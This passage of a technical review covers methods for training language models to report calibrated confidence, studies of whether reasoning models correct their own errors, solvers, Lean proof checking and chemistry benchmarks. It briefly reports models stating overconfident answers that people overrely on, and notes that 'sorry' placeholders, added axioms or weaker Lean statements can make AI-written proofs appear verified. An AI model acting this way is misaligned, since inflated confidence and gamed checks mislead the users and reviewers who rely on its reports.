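| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
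| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

In all five rows, the error fell on practised tasks and rose on unfamiliar ones. The first row suggests why. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, but hardly changed on the unfamiliar tasks (53.3% to 53.9%). If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, these figures imply that its average confidence rose from about 93% to about 100% on both HotpotQA and the unfamiliar tasks, and that the error fell on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

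*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise during ordinary training of Qwen3-8B, from an average confidence of about 0.88 to more than 0.98. The reward does not discourage a model from putting all its probability on one correct response. The paper argues that the rise is built into the reward because the best possible model would do this, but a model that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns just as much. A model that has become more consistent on its training problems may also give wrong answers more consistently on other problems.

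Users' reactions may add to the pressure toward confident guesses, because developers also train models on human ratings. A 2025 paper states its finding in its title, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. In an experiment from *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong statements when it made them plainly and 34% when it hedged them. This shows that hedging lowers acceptance, but not that people dislike it, since hedging is meant to help people reject wrong statements. If a training signal counts acceptance as success, however, it penalizes hedging even when the hedge helps the user.

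### The Brier score

To reward accurate confidence, a developer needs a score that is best when the reported number equals the true chance of being right. The Brier score, which meteorologists have used for forecasts since 1950, has this property. It is the squared difference between the reported confidence q and the outcome a, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

(q − a)²

Lower is better. Suppose an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. The average cost depends on the report:

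- **Reporting 0.6** costs 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24.
- **Reporting 1.0** costs 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40.

In general, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects how uncertain the answer is, and no report can reduce it. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, which here is 0.4² = 0.16.

The penalty has to use the squared distance between q and a. If it used the plain distance, a model with a 60% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 for reporting 1.0, so it would score better by exaggerating its confidence.

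### One reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence figure, and its reward is the usual 1 or 0 minus the Brier score:

reward = a − (q − a)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one scores −0.81. A wrong answer given with 10% confidence scores −0.01.

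A model could secure a perfect Brier score by giving answers that are certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence, but its total reward would be exactly 0. If it reports its confidence accurately, an answer with chance p of being correct earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which rises from 0 as p increases. The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting the true chance that it is correct. Damani and colleagues prove this, and show that it fails for some other scores. With the logarithmic score, for example, an accurately reported answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct earns 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn more.

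The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each question. Calibration error was 0.03 with RLCR, compared with 0.37 with ordinary training, while accuracy was slightly lower, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error only to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis.

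RLCR's calibration error was 0.21 on six unfamiliar sets of questions, less than half the error after ordinary training but seven times its own error on HotpotQA. When the researchers sampled several incompatible answers to the same unfamiliar question, the model's confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals interfere when one reward combines them. Suppose a model is overconfident, but its more confident attempts are more often right. Training can then lower its average confidence by making confident attempts rarer, which removes some of its best answers. This is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which describes the best end point of training, not the steps towards it.

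Their method, DCPO, scores the answer and the stated confidence separately. The correctness score changes only the probabilities of the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence score changes only those of the confidence figure. The target for that figure combines whether the attempt was right with the share of all attempts at the same question that were right. If six of ten attempts are right and both parts have equal weight, the target is 0.8 for a right attempt and 0.3 for a wrong one.

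Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128. RLCR had 56.5% and 0.139, so the two methods differed mainly in accuracy. Ordinary training reached 60.4% accuracy, but only 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence, as it does under RLCR. Compared with that fairer baseline, RLCR was about one point less accurate on average, although it was seven points less accurate on the 30 problems of AIME 2024.

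It is unclear whether RLCR or DCPO is better, because other researchers' results conflict. Wang and colleagues found RLCR slightly more accurate than ordinary training on mathematics, and DCPO slightly better calibrated than RLCR. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics by 2.4 points and that DCPO had a larger calibration error (0.217) than either RLCR (0.159) or ordinary training (0.199).

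DCPO's formula may contribute to this because it penalises the distance between the reported confidence and the target without squaring it. In the example with six right attempts out of ten, a model that can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones ought to report 0.6. But the average penalty for reporting 0.6 is 0.24, while for 0.8 it is only 0.20. The paper's proof that DCPO leads to accurate confidence assumes a score without this flaw.

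### Reports that cluster on a few values

A calibration reward can only reinforce confidence reports that the model produces. Wang and colleagues asked three open models for ten responses to each of many mathematics problems, and fewer than 5% of the responses reported a confidence below 50%. At a rate of 5%, a group of eight independent attempts has a 66% chance of containing no report below 50%, in which case the model can't learn from the group that low confidence can be rewarded. Similarly, training rarely reinforces gradual reasoning if the model rarely uses it.

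RLCR didn't remove the clustering. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

CalibSFT, the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, is an extra stage before reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times.
2. The researchers replace the confidence figure in each response with an average of two numbers: the share of the 50 responses that were right, and 1 or 0 for the response itself.
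3. They select equal numbers of responses for each confidence value, because 61% of the values are otherwise exactly 0 or 1.
4. They train the model to reproduce the confidence figures in all the selected responses, but the reasoning only in the correct ones.

So the model learns to attach low confidence to its mistakes without learning to repeat them. The table compares results for Qwen3-8B with and without this stage. The last column shows AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5.

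| Training | ECE, mathematics | ECE, unfamiliar tasks | AUROC, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.324 | 0.681 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.104 | 0.173 | 0.728 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.612 |

Three other reinforcement-learning methods also improved, and average accuracy rose by more than a point. On its own, CalibSFT matched RLCR's calibration on mathematics, but on unfamiliar tasks it ranked answers worse than the untrained model (0.612 against 0.657). The extra stage seems to let the model report a wide range of confidence levels, and reinforcement learning then improves how the model uses them.

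Fan and colleagues avoid written numbers altogether. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. At a fixed place after the answer, the software reads the probability of each and calculates

confidence = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

If the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01, the confidence is 0.75. This number is always the same for the same text, whereas a confidence figure the model writes out is sampled and can vary. It also changes smoothly with the network's weights, so the training software can calculate directly how to adjust them to bring the number closer to its target. CREDO also uses the confidence to weight training on the answers, with more weight on attempts whose outcome differs most from what the model expected.

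CREDO produces a much finer confidence scale. In mathematics, it offered 372 usable thresholds for deciding which answers to trust, compared with 15 to 22 for models trained to write their confidence as a number or trained only on correctness. Among the more confident half of answers, 98.6% were right with CREDO and 95.8% with DCPO. CREDO's model was also more accurate overall, so better confidence estimates explain only part of this difference. After training on programming alone, CREDO's calibration error on mathematics was 0.117, compared with 0.170 for RLCR.

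### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee object that in earlier methods the model states its confidence only in its answer, although a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. In their method, RL-ARC, the model also states its confidence in its reasoning. RL-ARC subtracts a further penalty from RLCR's reward. This penalty grows with the gap between the two confidence scores when the answer is right, and with the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

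Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error was lower with RL-ARC than with RLCR, at 0.18 versus 0.22 on mathematics and 0.16 versus 0.20 on unfamiliar tasks. Its accuracy was also 1.7 points higher on mathematics and 1.3 points higher on unfamiliar tasks. For Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC lowered calibration error on unfamiliar tasks by 0.05 and raised accuracy by 0.6 points. For a Llama model, it lowered calibration error on those tasks by 0.09 and raised accuracy by 1.2 points.

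These gains may have little to do with judging the reasoning, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is sound. A flawed argument that reaches the right answer still earns the highest reward when both figures are high. The added penalties also favour lower confidence in general. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, the best confidence to report is about 0.48. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, so lowering their confidence in this way would reduce the calibration error there even if their judgement didn't improve. The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this explanation, since its AUROC on unfamiliar tasks stayed at 0.54, barely better than chance. But the AUROC for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.66 to 0.69, so a general drop in confidence probably doesn't explain all of the gains.

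### What hidden states add

A model's internal activity, or hidden states, can carry information about whether its answer is right that is missing from its stated confidence. Researchers extract this information by training probes to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the hidden states. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, probes on a forecasting model had a much lower calibration error than the model's stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a reasoning model on factual questions, using a probe at the point where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. The probe also stayed well calibrated on question sets it hadn't been trained on. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes did better than stated confidence in all three subject areas tested, and mostly worked better after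 the model had written its solution than before.

The comparison favours the probe, because it has learned from thousands of marked answers. As with stated confidence, a low calibration error is not enough, because a probe also has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and some probes do this poorly. The probe that Damani and colleagues trained on the last layer of their ordinarily trained model had a fairly low calibration error of 0.10 on HotpotQA, but its AUROC was only 0.55. On unfamiliar tasks its calibration error was 0.38.

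A probe may also detect only how hard a question is, rather than anything about the particular answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this in models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the researcher had accounted for difficulty. But they did help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

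Perhaps a model's stated confidence doesn't reflect the information it has about its accuracy because the number mainly expresses something else. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to submit the answer or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In other work that the paper reviews, the pattern of activity linked to accuracy was almost unrelated to the one behind the stated number.

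Training may therefore work partly by connecting the two. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a reward equivalent to RLCR's and examined how the network produced its confidence figure. Before training, the network put most of the probability on high figures for both right and wrong answers. After training, the last layers shifted probability towards low figures for many of the wrong answers, while the rest of the network's activity changed little. They conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had.

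### Better confidence, same answers

All these experiments trained open models, mostly from the Qwen family, with at most about 8 billion parameters. The training tasks were mainly mathematics, programming or factual questions. Fan and colleagues found that CREDO's calibration advantage grew between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but we can't infer from this how the methods would work on the largest models.

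Better calibration also does not correct most wrong answers. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors that they classed as strongly overconfident dropped from 88.6% to 3.9%. A user of the trained model would still get a wrong answer almost two times in three, but would usually have the model's lower confidence as a warning.

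The warning is more useful if it comes early enough to act on. Guo and colleagues trained a second model to write an "uncertain" marker in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and scored 0 with it. Under these rewards, using the marker earns more points on average when the chance of being right is below about 57%. A system that used the marker to decide when to look up more information triggered a lookup for 88.2% of the wrong answers, up from 15.1% before training.

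This model's own accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5% across six sets of factual questions, but this may be because it gave a final answer more often, not because marking doubts helped it to resolve them. Only 58.9% of its responses contained a line with a final answer before training, compared with 99.9% afterwards. If responses without that line counted as wrong, accuracy among the rest was about 30% before training and 29% after.

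## Whether models can find and correct their own errors

Correcting an error requires detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the mistake, and repairing it. In the earlier puzzle of counting the even three-digit numbers that use the digits 1, 2, 3 and 4 at most once each, a model that has answered 24 must detect that its count includes odd numbers such as 123. It must trace this to the last digit, for which it allowed all four choices. Then it must count again with only 2 or 4 in that place, which gives 12. Comparing accuracy before and after a check doesn't show which of these steps failed.

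In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models could not correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Reasoning models have since learned to re-examine their answers unprompted, which raises the question of how often this helps.

### What happens after the first answer

Most reflection only confirms the answer a model already has. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every line where a chain reached a possible answer, and people checked 426 of these marks and agreed with 94%. The researchers treated the text between two successive answers as one reflection.

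More than 90% of reflections repeated the previous answer, whether right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure makes self-correction look rarer than it is. Reflection can't correct an answer that is already right, and a model may confirm a corrected answer several times. If it corrects its first answer and then confirms the new one four times, only one reflection in five counts as a correction. The change in accuracy is a better measure. If 80% of first answers and 83% of final answers are right, reflection has reduced the number of errors by 15%. The study also doesn't count errors that a model catches before its first answer.

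Models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. On MATH-500, they reached a first answer early and rechecked it repeatedly, while on AIME problems they reached one later and checked it fewer times. This may be partly because an easy answer takes little computation to derive again, but it means that models check least on the problems they are most likely to get wrong.

Kang and colleagues also trained two small models on chains of thought cut off after one to six answers, keeping the total amount of text equal across cutoffs. Training on chains with six answers raised accuracy by 4.05 points compared with training on chains with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and reflection for only 0.3. However, they selected chains that reached the right answer more than six times, so the training text may have contained few corrections to learn from.

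### Mistakes that carry over

A model that writes several solutions in one chain of thought can carry a mistake from one to the next. *FoE* (short for "forest of errors"; Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to mark the errors in a chain and rate how likely each earlier error was to have caused each later one. This groups the errors into trees, each starting from one root error. In one example, a model has to work out how many spins it takes to see all four letters on a spinner. It tracks only how many different letters have appeared, which works only if the letters are equally likely, and gets several later parts of the question wrong for the same reason. Correcting a root error slowed the growth of new errors, but correcting only its consequences did not.

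Later solutions had more errors than first ones. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, first solutions averaged 6.9 trees of about 7.1 errors each, and later ones averaged 8.1 trees of about 8.4 errors each. These totals, roughly 49 and 68 errors, seem far too high for a single solution. Many of the marked errors are probably harmless or not errors at all, so the comparison between first and later solutions is more useful than the counts.

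The researchers also compared whether first and later solutions were right, leaving out cases where both were. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, both were wrong in 79.9% of the remaining cases, only the first was right in 13.0%, and only the later one was right in 7.1%. When the first solution was wrong, the later one was also wrong 79.9/(79.9 + 7.1) = 92% of the time. The paper reports this rate as 75% to 83% across its models, which is too low because its total includes cases where the first solution was right.

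The same problem makes the harm from later solutions look larger than it is. The paper warns that they may turn a right first solution into a wrong answer up to 21.2% of the time, but that figure leaves out every case where the first solution and the final answer were both right. If both were right in 70% of all cases, for example, Qwen3-32B's figure of 13.0% would mean that only about 5% of its right first solutions ended in wrong answers.

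Jiang and colleagues found more losses than gains, while Kang and colleagues found a small net gain for every model, including Qwen3-8B, which both teams tested. The results likely differ because Kang and colleagues compared the first answer with the final one, and a wrong later solution doesn't always become the final answer. In both studies, wrong first answers usually stayed wrong.

Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that it had made an error early in its reasoning. In a "fake correction", the model edits its text but continues with the faulty reasoning.

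| When the prompt came | True correction | Fake correction | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the first solution | 67.1% | 32.4% | 0.5% |
| During later solutions | 4.7% | 64.2% | 31.1% |

Since the prompt signalled that there was an error, the model struggled in later solutions to find or fix it, not to notice that it existed. By then the model had also written much more text that depended on the mistake.

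### Telling a model which answers are wrong

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested error detection and repair separately. They showed five models their earlier answers and asked them to keep or revise each one. In the main test, the model saw a mathematics question with a chosen answer, which might be wrong, and had to pick which of four explanations led to that answer.

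The five models revised their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, so they could often detect their errors. But their accuracy hardly changed. It rose from 94.8% to 95.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and fell by 0.1 to 1.4 points for the other four.

A little arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right, and that a model revises 5% of the right ones and 25% of the wrong ones. It spoils four right answers and changes five wrong ones. If it picks at random from the three remaining options, it repairs fewer than two of those five, so accuracy falls to about 78%. In general, if a share a of the answers is right and the model repairs a share r of the wrong answers it revises, revision pays off only if it revises wrong answers more than

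a / ((1 − a) × r)

times as often as right ones. Here that is 0.8/(0.2 × 1/3) = 12 times, and the model managed only five.

The researchers next told the models whether each answer was right, without revealing the correct one. Accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than with unaided revision. Much of the gain came from keeping right answers, which the models did at least 97% of the time. They were less reliable at correcting wrong ones. A model that dropped its wrong answer and guessed at random among the other three would be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%, but Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected only about 17%. Those two must often have kept the wrong answer or switched to another tempting wrong one.

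People who followed the same procedure without being told which answers were wrong improved from 83% to 88% on average. Tao and colleagues argue that models can't improve this way because a model's earlier answer contains no new information about the right one. But the people had no new information either, and further calculation can expose an error without any. For example, multiplying 997 by a proposed inverse can show that the inverse is wrong, even though the question already contained everything needed to find the right one. The result is better read as a finding about the models tested, most of them from 2024 or early 2025, although GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern.

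The prompt's wording matters too. It asked models to agree or disagree with "another annotator", which may have encouraged needless changes. On a second task, rating film reviews, a neutral prompt led to far fewer revisions and did less harm.

Models may do no better when they explain their mistakes before trying again. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write original trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one. Only 23% of the first attempts met the rules. The researchers told the models which questions had failed, then asked them to explain why and write replacements. When a replacement also failed, it had the same type of fault as the original 85% of the time, compared with about 75% expected if faults were drawn at random from those the models commonly made.

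The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44% after reflection. That rise means only about 27% of the replacements were valid, barely more than the share of first attempts. A plain instruction to retry also did about as well as two of the three kinds of reflection. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from trying again rather than from reflection.

### Finding the first mistake

Reflection can greatly reduce the number of tries a problem takes if it finds the earliest mistake. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, with two options at each step and only one right sequence. A solver guessing whole solutions would succeed about once in a million tries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A solver that finds its first wrong step after each failure, and avoids that option from then on, needs at most 21 tries.

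Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, prove a general version of this result. The model needs only a reasonable chance of finding the first mistake after seeing the same failure repeatedly. Finding only late mistakes is much less useful. If the solver in the example could recognise mistakes only in the last ten steps, its chance of getting the first step right might not improve for about a thousand tries, because it would have to rule out the many ways of continuing from a bad start.

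The researchers planted one error in each arithmetic chain or solved equation and asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct for the earliest wrong step. It often named the step with the error, and less often a later one. This is direct evidence that even a small model can locate early mistakes, but the problems were simple, the question implied that there was an error, and the model didn't have to correct it.

In a second experiment, Wolf and colleagues estimated a 1.5-billion-parameter model's chance of success before and after each self-correction on AIME 2025. They looked only at chains that ended with the right answer. Most corrections barely changed that chance and some lowered it, but a few raised it greatly. Rare but valuable corrections would also produce the small average gains that Kang and colleagues measured.

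A different problem in many failed chains was that the model rejected a line of reasoning, then later returned to it and looped. The theory assumes that a model never resumes from a step it has rejected, so finding a mistake is not enough if the model doesn't act on what it found.

### When voting helps

Self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers, doesn't require a model to find any mistakes. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one with probability p. In 11 independent samples, the majority is right if at least six samples are, which has probability

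Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of 11. If p is 60%, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If p is 40%, it is right only about 25% of the time. With 101 samples, the figures are about 98% and 2%. Voting strengthens whichever answer the model favours, so a shared error gains support that looks like independent confirmation.

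When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread across different answers. Errors caused by shortcuts usually aren't spread out in this way.

A model's average accuracy doesn't show whether voting will help. A model that scores 60% on a test of two-option questions might have a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, in which case 11 votes would raise its score to about 75%. Or it might always get the same 60% of the questions right and the rest wrong, and voting would leave its score at 60%.

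Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, tried to identify repeated errors from token probabilities in a single response. They trained a simple classifier to predict failure from either the opening of a chain of thought or all of it. If the opening predicted failure better, they called the pattern "committed failure", reasoning that the model had settled on a wrong path early. They found this pattern in 14 of 23 combinations of model and test.

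The evidence is weaker than that count suggests. The opening's average advantage was only 0.013 on a scale where perfect prediction scores 1. The researchers also chose the best of several opening lengths and applied the label only where the opening did better, so unsurprisingly all 14 showed an advantage.

The voting experiment covered just three models, with 15 answers to each GPQA-Diamond question, and only one of the models showed the pattern of early commitment. Agreement between answers predicted failure far better than token probabilities did for all three (about 0.78 against 0.42). Adding token probabilities to the agreement rate improved prediction least for the model that committed early, although the paper's account implies that agreement should be least reliable for that model. These differences could be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't show that early commitment makes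 voting fail.

Different models can also make the same errors, which limits what voting can correct. In the study by Tao and colleagues, a vote among the five models' first answers was right 85.1% of the time, above the models' average of 82.1% but well below DeepSeek-R1's 94.8%. If models read one another's reasoning, a wrong argument from one can also persuade the others.

### Handing the search to a solver

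A symbolic solver is a program that takes precisely stated constraints and searches for a solution that meets them all. When a choice leads to a contradiction, the solver goes back and tries another. The language model only has to translate the problem into code.

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o. The tasks included Zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house, with which pet and so on. With five houses and five features, there are 120⁵ possible arrangements, or about 25 billion. (The paper's formula would give 600, because it adds the numbers of arrangements for each feature instead of multiplying them.) The table shows accuracy in per cent, with Python as the coding language.

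| Task | Chain of thought | Code, no example in prompt | Code, one example in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy Zebra puzzles | 77.9 | 69.7 | 96.4 |
| Hard Zebra puzzles | 8.9 | 26.5 | 62.1 |
| Word problems with large numbers | 69.1 | 75.7 | 72.6 |
| Word problems with the answer given and an input missing | 90.3 | 87.6 | 87.5 |

The solver helped most on hard Zebra puzzles, where the clues are explicit but the search is long. It did worse than a chain of thought on problems that depend on unstated everyday knowledge. On a test of whether a conclusion follows from written facts, GPT-4o scored 81.8% with a chain of thought but only 27.4% when it translated the facts into the logic language Prolog, often because the translation left out something a reader would take for granted. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer reasoning models may need less help with such puzzles.

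The example in the prompt showed the model how to translate a problem sentence by sentence, and its large effect on the Zebra puzzles suggests that translation was the main difficulty. A solver can't detect a bad translation if the code runs. If a model left "even" out of the counting puzzle, the solver would return 24, the correct answer to a different question.

### What a proof checker guarantees

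Proof checkers such as Lean offer the strongest guarantee of any verifier. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects it and reports where the problem is. The model therefore doesn't have to detect the error itself and has much less to do to locate it, and it can keep attempting repairs until the proof passes.

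On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did. Lean would have rejected the faulty step if the proof had been formalized.

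Lean code guarantees only the statement it proves, which may not be the paper's main result. TheHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes Xena's count that of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 (13%) have code that doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper, so people still have to check the full proof.

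A file can also run without containing a complete proof. Lean has a placeholder called "sorry", which lets an author postpone part of a proof. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, calls it a "universal proof" because it closes any goal, true or false. An author can also add an axiom that assumes what the proof was supposed to show. Readers can test for both, and Xena recommends doing so before relying on AI-written code. Lean itself has had a bug that affected its ability to reject false proofs.

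Some tools compare a finished proof with a separate "challenge file", which states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. This stops a model from proving an easier theorem without anyone noticing. But as Rute (2025) notes, the statement in the challenge file can be wrong, so someone still has to compare it with the original problem. That is usually far less work than checking a long proof, but people make mistakes at it too. According to *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements* (2025), researchers were still finding errors and unprovable theorems in April 2025 in miniF2F, a widely used set of formal mathematics problems released in 2021.

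## Errors and overstatement on chemistry, physics and research tasks

Chemists often write molecules as SMILES strings, a text notation in which letters stand for atoms. In toluene, written Cc1ccccc1, the capital C is the carbon outside the ring, each small c is a carbon in the ring, and the two 1s mark where the ring closes. Suppose a model counts carbons by counting the letter C, capital or small. It correctly gets seven for toluene. It also gets seven for chlorobenzene, Clc1ccccc1, but that molecule has only six carbons because "Cl" stands for chlorine.

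A single answer that chlorobenzene has seven carbons could be a slip. Fluorobenzene is a useful comparison because it also has six carbons, but counting the letter C in its SMILES string, Fc1ccccc1, gives the right answer. A model that repeatedly answers six for fluorobenzene and seven for chlorobenzene is probably counting letters. The main scientific benchmarks aren't built around pairs like this, so they seldom reveal the cause of the errors they find.

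### Reaction mechanisms

A reaction mechanism is the sequence of steps by which starting materials turn into products. Each step must start from the molecule the previous step produced, and must conserve atoms and charge. *oMeBench* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) tests models on 196 expert-checked reactions with 858 steps in total. For each step, the model writes the resulting molecule in SMILES and picks the step's type from a list of 30.

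Each step has a weight, and the weights for a reaction add up to 1. A step earns credit only if the model names the right kind of step. For the partial score, that credit is the step's weight times the similarity between the model's molecule and the correct one, or zero if the similarity is too low. Suppose a mechanism has three steps with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A model gets the first exactly right, names the second correctly but writes a molecule with a similarity of 0.8, and skips the third. Its partial score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Its score on a stricter measure, which requires the exact molecule, is 0.2.

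In the paper's current version, which tests models from 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest partial score, 51.3 out of 100. It scored 77.1 on easy reactions and 36.9 on hard ones. Yet 99.2% of the molecules it wrote were valid SMILES, so even its wrong mechanisms consisted mostly of validly written molecules.

Xu and Zhang classified the errors of an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Invalid or inconsistent structures made up 35.4% of them, and skipped steps made up 20.8%. Performance also fell as mechanisms got longer. The benchmark averages scores over steps, so independent errors at a constant rate wouldn't cause this drop. Either the steps in long mechanisms are harder, or one mistake causes errors in the steps after it.

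A model could skip steps because it settles on the product before working out the route, which would resemble premature convergence, or because it doesn't know those steps. The researchers didn't measure when the model settled on its answer.

On *oMeBench*, models did better on common kinds of reaction step, such as substitution and addition, than on rearrangements and steps involving radicals. Xu and Zhang infer that the models rely mainly on surface patterns. That is plausible, but the less common steps may also be harder, and models have probably seen fewer examples of them. Researchers could test for a shortcut by taking a reaction that normally proceeds by substitution and changing one condition, such as using a bulkier base, so that elimination becomes the main route. A model that still answered "substitution" would be relying on the surface pattern. Without such a test, the results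 don't establish that a shortcut causes the weakness on less common steps.

Adding three similar worked reactions to the prompt improved nearly all the models, while random examples helped little. After training on the researchers' larger set of reactions, a model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both gains may depend partly on overlap with the test, because the extra reactions come from templates that experts derived from the test set, with different side groups filled in. The researchers removed exact matches and checked for close copies, but a reaction can follow the same steps as a test question with different-looking molecules.

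### Reading a molecule's structure

*ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, November 2026) has 203 difficult questions, mostly on organic chemistry. Ten models answered each question eight times. Their scores ranged from 11.6% to 27.8%, with Gemini 3 Pro highest, and human experts scored 36.3%. The paper did not test any of the newest leading models.

The researchers grouped the questions by skill and counted some questions towards several skills. The table shows scores as percentages. The averages in the last column come from the paper's results for the ten models.

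| Skill | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the type of reaction | 21.7 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Writing a structure in context | 20.2 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Calculating and counting | 54.8 | 27.5 | 30.6 |
| Linking structure to properties | 39.6 | 45.0 | 35.3 |
| Predicting which product dominates | 29.1 | 36.0 | 24.9 |
| Thinking in three dimensions | 19.1 | 20.7 | 16.1 |

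Hu and colleagues describe calculating and counting as the exception to the models' weakness, and say this is because it depends least on understanding structures. But only three of the ten models did better on it than on linking structure to properties, and it accounts for only 17 of the 262 points. Scores for writing structures were more consistently low, with no model above 20.2%.

A second set of 50 simple questions tested the basic skills separately. Reasoning models predicted the properties of compounds with about 90% accuracy. The ten models converted a compound's common name into SMILES with 29.4% to 56.6% accuracy, and into the systematic name, which describes the structure in words, with 44.5% to 78.8% accuracy.

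A model could therefore give accurate information about a compound without being able to write down its structure. It may have learned the properties along with the name, just as someone can know what quinine is for without knowing how its atoms connect. That would become a shortcut if the model gave the same properties to a compound with a similar name but a very different structure. Hu and colleagues didn't test this, so their results also show a weakness without establishing its cause.

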